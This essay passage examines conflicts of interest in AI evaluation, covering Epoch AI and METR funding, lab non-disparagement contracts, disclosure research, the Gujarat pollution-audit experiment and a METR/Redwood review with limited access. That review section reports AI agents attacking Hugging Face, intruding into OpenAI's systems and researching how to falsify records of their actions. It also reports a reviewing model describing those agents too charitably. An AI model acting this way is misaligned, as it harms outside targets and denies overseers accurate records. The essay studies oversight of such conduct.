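Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Epoch AI held back some problems to check for this. In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own test of the released version of o3, which scored only about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, so the gap doesn't prove that the first score was dishonest. But Epoch AI acted independently by publishing a lower score than its funder had advertised. Its main failure was signing a contract that kept the funder's name secret while others relied on the test.

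Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists paid work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. It also lists METR as the client for a software engineering benchmark, which is relevant to readers who treat results from METR and Epoch AI as independent of each other.

### METR's rules on money

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from labs for its evaluations. It does accept free access to models and free tokens (the units in which labs charge for a model's use), and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. According to its fundraising page on Every.org, it can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

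Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would take gifts from individual lab employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR seems to have tightened the rule since then. The tighter rule means turning down money that METR could use, since Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited how many people it could hire while labs were raising salaries so fast.

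The short version of the rule doesn't mention former employees who still own shares, or a charity that collects money from lab staff and chooses the recipients itself. If such a charity gave METR a grant, no lab employee would have chosen METR as the recipient, but the charity might still avoid upsetting its donors.

### Grants from people with Anthropic shares

The amounts involved are very large compared with the field's present budget. If 1% of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion, roughly five times what Coefficient Giving has put into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

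Critics of this money expect donors to influence the field by choosing which groups to fund, not by demanding friendly reports. Anthropic's employees hear much the same news, share many friends and advisers, and will be richer if the company succeeds. They may sincerely prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic continuing to build powerful models. A group that tests those models could then grow quickly, while one that wants to stop their development would struggle. Success at preventing a catastrophe is also hard to measure, so donors will probably rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom are close to the labs.

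Employees don't all agree, however, and some of Anthropic's may give to its critics. Governments and foundations with no connection to AI companies are also spending more on AI safety, which could dilute the donors' influence.

One critic has made predictions for the next five years that could test the worry about capture. If the worry is justified, the critic expects money from Anthropic shares to rise above 40% of the funding of AI safety non-profits, and organisations that recommend binding limits on labs to grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would accept being wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

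The 40% figure would show dependence, not capture. Growth rates are more informative, but an organisation may also grow slowly because its work is poor, and the incidents of 2026 may have brought new donors to groups that want strict limits. Funders could help test the critic's claim by recording every application and having independent reviewers score the proposals without seeing the applicants' views on labs. If critical groups received less money than other groups with the same scores, the critic's case would be much stronger.

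### Contracts that forbid criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the document, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it (reposted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. According to *OpenAI exodus*, the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up to avoid signing made up 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by a separate confidentiality agreement.

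Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company then wrote to former employees about releasing them from the agreement. In *OpenAI fallout*, a discussion of the affair, one reader worried that the company might have written to only some of them, since anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, though others may also have been released, since most people have no reason to announce it. Several on the list had moved to jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI. They included the head of governance at Apollo Research, the chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Paul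 Christiano, then head of safety at its American counterpart.

Christiano didn't discuss his agreement publicly until September 2026, when people asked about it after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He confirmed that he had signed the standard one, but disagreed with a questioner's account of what it meant legally and in practice. He also said that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still owned none, so the company couldn't have used shares to keep him quiet during that time. One person who had raised the matter found his explanation reasonable. Still, for more than two years a senior government safety official had not said publicly whether a contract limited what he could say about a leading lab.

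Anthropic had used such agreements too. After Oliver Habryka said so in July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them, and wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's version was harsher because people risked losing pay they had already earned, but a former employee of either company might have stayed silent because of a contract.

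An evaluator could fix much of this without a lab's help. It could ask new staff whether they have signed an agreement not to criticise a lab, and keep anyone still bound by one away from work on that lab. It could then publish a statement that nobody on an evaluation was under such an agreement with the lab being evaluated.

### When disclosure backfires

Many organisations respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar, with advice from people who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers recommended even higher values when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when they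 didn't know about the conflict.

Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or they may have been making up for the discount they expected listeners to apply. A professional evaluator has a reputation to protect and colleagues who can criticise her report, so she may behave better than a stranger advising on a jar of coins. But the experiment shows that we can't rely on readers to correct for a bias just because they know about it. Readers can't easily tell whether "we received free access from the lab" should make them trust a result 5% less or 50% less.

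If writers don't disclose a conflict of interest, policymakers can't judge whether it matters. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise an article by 17 authors who wanted strong evidence before governments committed to strict AI rules. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that such rules might affect. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. Casper and colleagues favour more regulation themselves, and the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

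Disclosure is therefore a minimum. It lets other people investigate a conflict, but it doesn't remove the reason to please the company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of removing that reason comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement over two years.

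The old system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

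The study covered 473 factories near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
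- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, where they would attract less suspicion than very low readings. Such false readings were 80% (23 percentage points) less common under the new system.

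Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

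Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, and they argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe its auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could win business by being known as lenient.

The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. Many Gujarati auditors probably knew their reports were false, and money and inspections are good at stopping deliberate cheating. An AI evaluator is more likely to be sincere, like the advisers in the company valuation experiment. Random assignment might still help by stopping a lab from picking the evaluator whose outlook suited it.

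Back-checks would need changing too. A second chemist can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar reading, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they use different tests. Paying evaluators for agreement could push them all towards the same test. AI evaluators also write few reports. If each report had a 20% chance of a back-check, an evaluator who filed ten misleading reports would have an 89% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but one who filed two would have only a 36% chance. A body overseeing AI evaluators might have to repeat at least half of their tests.

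### Moving inspectors around

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They see far more than occasional visitors would, but they also get to know the people they inspect. The commission therefore normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the plant from scratch.

Limiting how long an auditor can serve seems sensible, but no experiment has shown that it prevents capture. In Gujarat, 29% of readings were false passes even though a three-year limit on audit firms was in force. Changing auditors does little good if the factory picks the next one. Nuclear inspectors work for the government, so a plant can't replace a strict inspector with a lenient one.

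Apollo Research's four-month stay at OpenAI leaves less time for friendships than seven years at a power plant, but it also leaves little time to learn how a huge company works. If Apollo wants OpenAI to invite it back, a short contract could give it more reason to please the lab, because renewal comes up sooner.

### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

The review of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is an example of access on a lab's terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms unusually fully. METR and Redwood Research wrote one report together. Two METR employees did the work with Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, who was on contract to METR. Their findings therefore count as one outside opinion, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue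 AI attack on Hugging Face*, counted two independent firms.

OpenAI brought the reviewers in and agreed seven questions with them. Six were close to questions METR had already recommended for such an investigation. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

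METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The reviewers needed the credits because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and say they can't rule out that it lied to them.

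The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, around the same time, METR set out what outsiders would need to investigate such an incident thoroughly. METR's access at OpenAI was narrower than that.

| What METR wanted | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
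| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| To interview staff | Talks with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since training was outside the scope |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the reviewers to quote 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. It also commented on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Emphasis and tone matter because, among other differences, company-sponsored medical studies had conclusions that matched their results less well than those of other studies.

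The reviewers kept one useful protection, a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without the text saying so. They wrote that it hadn't. A lab could still withhold details under this arrangement, but it would be harder to do so without readers knowing.

Although METR had avoided relying on OpenAI's money, it still needed to be invited back, and a footnote contains the most direct evidence of how this affected the review. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

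The report isn't flattering to OpenAI, though. It describes about 700 agents joining the attack, and others researching how to falsify the records of what they had done. The reviewers also complained about the data they were given, got more, and checked its coverage, which they probably wouldn't have done if they only wanted to please OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then traced 100 random messages back to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

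A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and has full control over what it publishes, and thought a law might be necessary for serious incidents. Such a law would deal with the problem in the footnote, since investigators with a legal right to access would depend less on being invited. Employees would also need protection, since Tomek Korbak's dismissal may have made others at OpenAI more careful about what they tell outsiders.

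### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

Embedded evaluators should see more than METR and Redwood did in six days. But OpenAI chose its four evaluators, just as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. The agreements may also limit what the public learns, since Reuters reported that labs have sought control over what evaluators publish. An evaluator should at least insist on a statement like the one in the Hugging Face report, and on the right to say publicly that it left early and why.

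Under the White House accord, each company hires its own external auditor, so an auditor who wants the job again next year has a reason to be lenient. The companies could voluntarily reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body choose each company's auditor. Since few organisations can do the work, the body could pick at random from those with the right skills, excluding any that hoped to sell the company other services.

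Illinois and California have both passed laws in this area. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they use outside assessors and to report how far assessors were involved in judging a new model's risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers, which could help evaluators who depend on staff to speak frankly. A state or national law that required audits could still recreate Gujarat's old system if it let labs choose and pay their auditors.

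What happens after a bad report would also matter. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, so honest readings gave the owners a reason to pollute less. Nobody knows whether the owners would have cut pollution if nobody had acted on the reports. Amodei's proposal to let a regulator block dangerous releases would give AI audits similar force.

### Journals, membership or courts

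Oliver Habryka has suggested that AI safety needs something like journals, membership or courts. These could supply some of what is missing without waiting for a government to act. He hasn't worked out the details, and one reader found his wider complaint about the labs' influence too vague to act on.

A journal could refuse to publish an evaluation unless its authors disclosed who paid, who chose the tests and who could edit the text. It could also accept evaluations for publication before anyone knew the results, so that a lab couldn't suppress a bad result by withdrawing its support. A membership body for evaluators could expel members who signed contracts that kept a funder's name secret, as Epoch AI's contract did. It could also run the common fund and assign the back-checks.

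A body like a court could hear complaints that a lab had suppressed a finding or that an evaluator had softened one. It could give the accused an orderly way to respond, which they rarely get on a forum. It could not force a lab to hand over documents, so it would work best if labs agreed in their contracts with evaluators to cooperate with it.

All these bodies could also be captured. Lab employees make up a large part of the field and would expect a vote, and in such a small community the judges would know most of the people who came before them. Excluding lab employees would remove some of the best-informed members and could leave the labs' opponents in charge. One compromise would be to let lab staff join but not decide cases about any lab, and to bring in judges from medicine, accounting or aviation who have no personal ties to either side. These outside judges would need help with the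 technical details, but they would recognise when a company is choosing its own inspector.
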